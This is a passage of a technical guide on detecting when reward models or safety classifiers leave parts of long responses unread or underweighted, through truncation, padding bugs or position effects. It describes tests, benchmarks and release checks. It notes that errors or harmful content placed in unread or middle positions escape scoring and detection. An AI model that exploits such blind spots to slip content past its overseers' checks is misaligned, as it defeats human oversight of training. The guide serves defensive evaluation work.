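| Tokens 401–440 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Tokens 1,001–1,040 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Tokens 1,451–1,490 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| Tokens 1,601–1,640 | −1.1 | 0.00 |
| Tokens 1,681–1,720 | −1.0 | 0.00 |
| Tokens 1,711–1,750 | −0.3 | 0.00 |
| Tokens 1,741–1,780 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tokens 2,401–2,440 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the shorter prompt, the effect disappears between tokens 1,711 and 1,741, which fits the expected cutoff at 1,728. The flaw at 1,711 has a small effect because the model receives only its first 18 tokens. With the longer prompt, the cutoff moves 200 tokens earlier, to 1,528. This shift is strong evidence of truncation, because a reward model that merely gave less weight to late text would not be expected to stop reacting exactly 200 tokens sooner.

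Results near the cutoff can be erratic. If the software doesn't restore the end token, a classifier reward model's score comes from a token inside or just after the flaw and may jump in either direction. The useful measurement is therefore the last position where the flaw has any effect, not the size of the effect there.

Once a sweep suggests that the software cuts the end of a response, a developer can find the last scored token by repeated halving. In a 3,000-token response, for example, the developer first replaces everything from token 1,500 onward and checks whether the score changes. If it does, the last scored token is at or after token 1,500, and the next replacement starts at token 2,250. About 12 comparisons are enough to find the token.

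The flaw's position relative to the final answer should vary. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), which examines experiments that corrupt parts of a model's written reasoning, found that the position most sensitive to corruption moved when the answer text moved. If every math solution in a test ends with "the answer is X", the end will look important because the answer is there. Using some responses that give the answer first and others that give it last separates the effect of position from the effect of the answer.

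### The prompt swap

A developer can detect left truncation by changing the prompt while keeping the response fixed. For the mortgage answer, the developer could change the two interest rates in the prompt so that the recommendation becomes wrong, without changing the number of tokens. Since the response is longer than the scoring limit, left truncation removes the whole prompt and the score stays the same. As a control, the same edit with a short answer should change the score.

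Deleting the prompt is a weaker test than altering it. Xu and colleagues measured how much a reward model's score changed when they altered math questions, using 32 solutions per question. Removing the question, which leaves nothing for the solution to contradict, generally changed the score least. Pairing the solution with a different question changed it more, and changing the question's numbers so that they contradicted the solution had the largest effect, especially on grade-school problems.

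A slight change to a prompt can measurably change a response's score. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical responses with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model after changing only the demographic group in the prompt. Responses scored about 0.24 higher on average when the prompt described a white or male user. This bias also shows that the model was using the prompt. If truncation had removed the prompts, the average difference would have been zero, apart from noise.

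Varying the length of the response shows how long it must be before left truncation removes a particular detail. In the running example, the software starts cutting when the response exceeds 1,728 tokens. An interest rate at token 150 of the input disappears when the response reaches 1,878 tokens, and the whole prompt is gone at 2,048. If changing that rate affects the score of an 1,800-token response but not of a 1,900-token one, the software is probably cutting from the left.

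The table shows the results to expect in the running example. The middle cut keeps 1,024 tokens from each end.

| What the software does | Tail swap | Depth sweep | Prompt swap | Last token before padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | Score changes | Effects at all depths | Score changes | End token |
| Cuts the end | No change | No effect after token 1,728 | Score changes | Ordinary token, unless restored |
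| Cuts the beginning | Score changes | No effect up to token 952 | No change | End token |
| Cuts the middle | Score changes | No effect from 705 to 1,976 | Score changes | End token |

### The end-token check

For a classifier reward model, the developer should also print the last few tokens before any padding and the position where the software reads the score. If the model was trained with an end token, the response should end with exactly one, and the score should come from that position. Some chat templates add other closing tokens, so the ending should match the one used in training. RewardBench's maintainers warn that forcing the tokenizer to add an end token sometimes produces two, which they expect to cause only small problems.

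This check can find unread text even when the software truncates nothing. *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* (Rocketknight1, 2025) changed how Hugging Face's library finds the last real token, but it missed one classifier, BioGPT's, which kept the old rule until Sun fixed it.

Suppose a 600-token text shares a batch with a 1,000-token one, so the software adds 400 padding tokens at its start. The old rule counts 600 real tokens and so reads the score at position 600 of the padded row, which is only the 200th token of the text. Under causal attention, the remaining 400 tokens cannot affect the score, although the model received and processed them. For a text of ℓ tokens in a row of width W, the number of tokens that can affect the score is

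2ℓ − W

as long as this is positive. A longer text elsewhere in the batch makes W larger and so leaves more of this one unread. Token counts would look normal, and a test on one response at a time would miss the fault because it would need no padding. The tests should therefore use batches of mixed lengths.

NVIDIA's *Padding in NeMo RL* documents a function that checks whether all the padding in a batch is on the right and returns an error message if it isn't. This check would not detect a missing end token or a truncated response.

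### Unread and underweighted text

Text is unread if nothing in it can change the score, and underweighted if the reward model uses it but gives it too little influence. Unread text usually starts or stops at a sharp boundary, and an error, a threat or a page of nonsense on the unread side has no effect. In underweighted text, a small error may do nothing, while harmful instructions lower the score slightly. Raising the scoring limit or fixing the code can solve the problem of unread text, but fixing underweighting requires a better reward model.

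Underweighting often depends on position. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) divided financial documents into three parts and found that language models detected errors best in the last part and worst in the middle. *LongGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers by placing harmful content at five depths. The classifiers detected it better at the two ends than at the three middle positions, and the average gap grew with length. For prompts, the gap rose from about 7 percentage points in the shortest texts to 31 at 16K tokens. For responses, it rose from almost nothing to 18 points, and harm was easiest to detect at the beginning at every length.

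A gradual decline of this kind suggests underweighting, but truncation can also produce it. If some test responses exceed the scoring limit and others don't, the flaw's average effect falls gradually even though each overlong response has a sharp cutoff. Developers should therefore group results by the number of tokens before the flaw, including the prompt, as well as by the flaw's relative position in the response.

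Two of the safety classifiers in *LongGuard* detected almost nothing at any position in texts of 8K to 16K tokens. Failure at every position doesn't rule out truncation. Cutting off one end of the text would normally leave content at some positions detectable, but a cut that also removed the classifier's instructions could make it fail everywhere.

### Long-form RewardBench and its needle test

*Long-form RewardBench*, a March 2026 benchmark for judging long responses, contains the published test closest to a depth sweep on reward models. It reports 1,816 items, but the sizes listed for its five categories add up to only about 1,580. The preferred responses average 3,208 tokens and the rejected ones 2,741, and the longest response has 36,545.

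| Category | Average length, preferred | Average length, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 1,463 | 1,013 |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 995 | 640 |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 6,182 | 5,878 |

With a 2,048-token scoring limit, the average preferred response in the last three categories would not fit even without a prompt.

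More than 15 language models wrote the responses. For most categories, GPT-4o scored them against criteria it had written for each task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked that the preferred response was clearly better than three others. A reward model is correct only if it ranks the preferred response above all three, so random guessing would score 25%. In the reasoning category, a program checked the solutions, and the reward model chooses between a correct and an incorrect response.

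A 3-billion-parameter classifier from Skywork got the best overall score, 74.9%, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 74.6%. Claude Opus 4 and a 70-billion-parameter AllenAI classifier both scored 74.4%, and GPT-4o scored 60.9%. Generative models did best on reasoning, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2% and most classifiers scored around 70%. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

The generative models scored much lower when they rated each response separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 73.6% to 40.8%, and GPT-4o from 60.9% to 41.1%. According to the paper, this happened because judges often gave different responses the same rating, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Because such ties are common, an unchanged rating is weak evidence that a judge didn't read a response's ending.

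The same paper's Long-form Needle-in-a-Haystack Test places known errors inside long responses. Gemini 2.5 wrote answers to 100 instructions at eight lengths, from 1K to 8K tokens. To make the worse response in each pair, the researchers inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase. They inserted a correct or harmless counterpart at the same place in the better response, so position and length were the same within a pair. The number of insertion points rose by one for every thousand tokens, so the total was

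100 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) × 2 = 7,200 pairs

with one error in each pair, if each insertion point produced a separate pair, as this total suggests. The factor of two covers factual and safety errors.

The researchers tested two reward models. GPT-4o's accuracy generally fell as responses got longer, and it was lowest when the error was in the middle. The accuracy of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama classifier hardly changed with length but was higher when the error was near the end. The paper presents these results as color maps without exact accuracies. It suggests that classifiers learn to give more weight to later text because preference pairs start with the same instruction and differ only afterward.

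The paper does not mention a truncation setting, so truncation could have contributed. Right truncation would have made the classifier worse at finding late errors, which is the opposite of what happened. Left truncation could improve results near the end by removing early errors from the input, but it should also have made accuracy fall with length. A 4,000-token limit, for example, would remove almost nothing from the short responses and about half of the 8K ones. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so underweighting is the likelier explanation.

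Cutting from one side also wouldn't explain GPT-4o's weakness in the middle, though cutting the middle could. A paired test would help settle both cases. Replacing the first thousand tokens of an 8K-token response with nonsense should change the classifier's score if it reads them, and replacing the middle should change GPT-4o's choice if it reads that part.

### A decision rule

The token and score tests together support the following rule:

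1. If the original and edited texts produce identical input tokens, the edited part is unread. Any difference in score is noise.
2. If the inputs differ, or the developer can't inspect them, compare the score changes with the noise floor. If an error, harmful content and nonsense all have no detectable effect past a boundary, but do have one before it, treat the text beyond the boundary as unread.
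3. If any of these edits moves the score by clearly more than the noise, the reward model reads at least part of the edited text. If the same edits have a much larger effect elsewhere, the text is underweighted.
4. If no edit has an effect anywhere, including in a short response, the test is inconclusive.

In step 2, the developer should look at the size of individual score changes as well as their average. If nonsense raises half of the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the average change is zero even though the text clearly affects the scores.

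If the boundary between the scored and unscored text shifts when the prompt gets longer, the likely cause is a scoring limit. If it shifts when other texts in the batch get longer, the cause may be the padding or the position from which the software reads the score.

### Making the tests a release check

A team can run these tests before each training run and whenever it changes the reward model, tokenizer, chat template, server version or either length limit. The test set should include the longest prompt and longest response that the pipeline allows, in batches like those used in training. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks is a poor substitute because few benchmark pairs depend on the end of a long response.

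For a pipeline meant to read everything, the release should fail if

- the software cuts any test response
- replacing the last paragraph of a long response, or changing a key fact in its prompt, has no detectable effect
- the score comes from the wrong position in any row.

A team that truncates on purpose should instead check that the cutoff is where it expects. In the running example, the depth sweep should put the cutoff at token 1,728. A result of 1,528 would mean the prompt or template is 200 tokens longer than expected.

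The release check also needs a test. If a developer lowers the scoring limit to 1,024 tokens, the check should fail, and the sweep should show a cutoff at token 704 of the response. If the check still passes, it is probably calling different code from the training loop.

These tests take little compute. With 100 responses, the tail swap requires 400 scores for the long versions, a sweep of eight depths requires 1,600, and a prompt swap with long and short responses requires 400. The total is 2,400 scores, plus a few hundred for the remaining controls and noise measurements. By comparison, Skywork's masking experiments used 4,096 responses in each training step.

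A pipeline that passes before training can still start truncating later, because policies often learn to write longer responses. At every step, the training loop should log the share of responses that are truncated and alert the team when it exceeds a preset threshold. The team can then repeat the tail-swap test on the policy's latest responses before continuing training.
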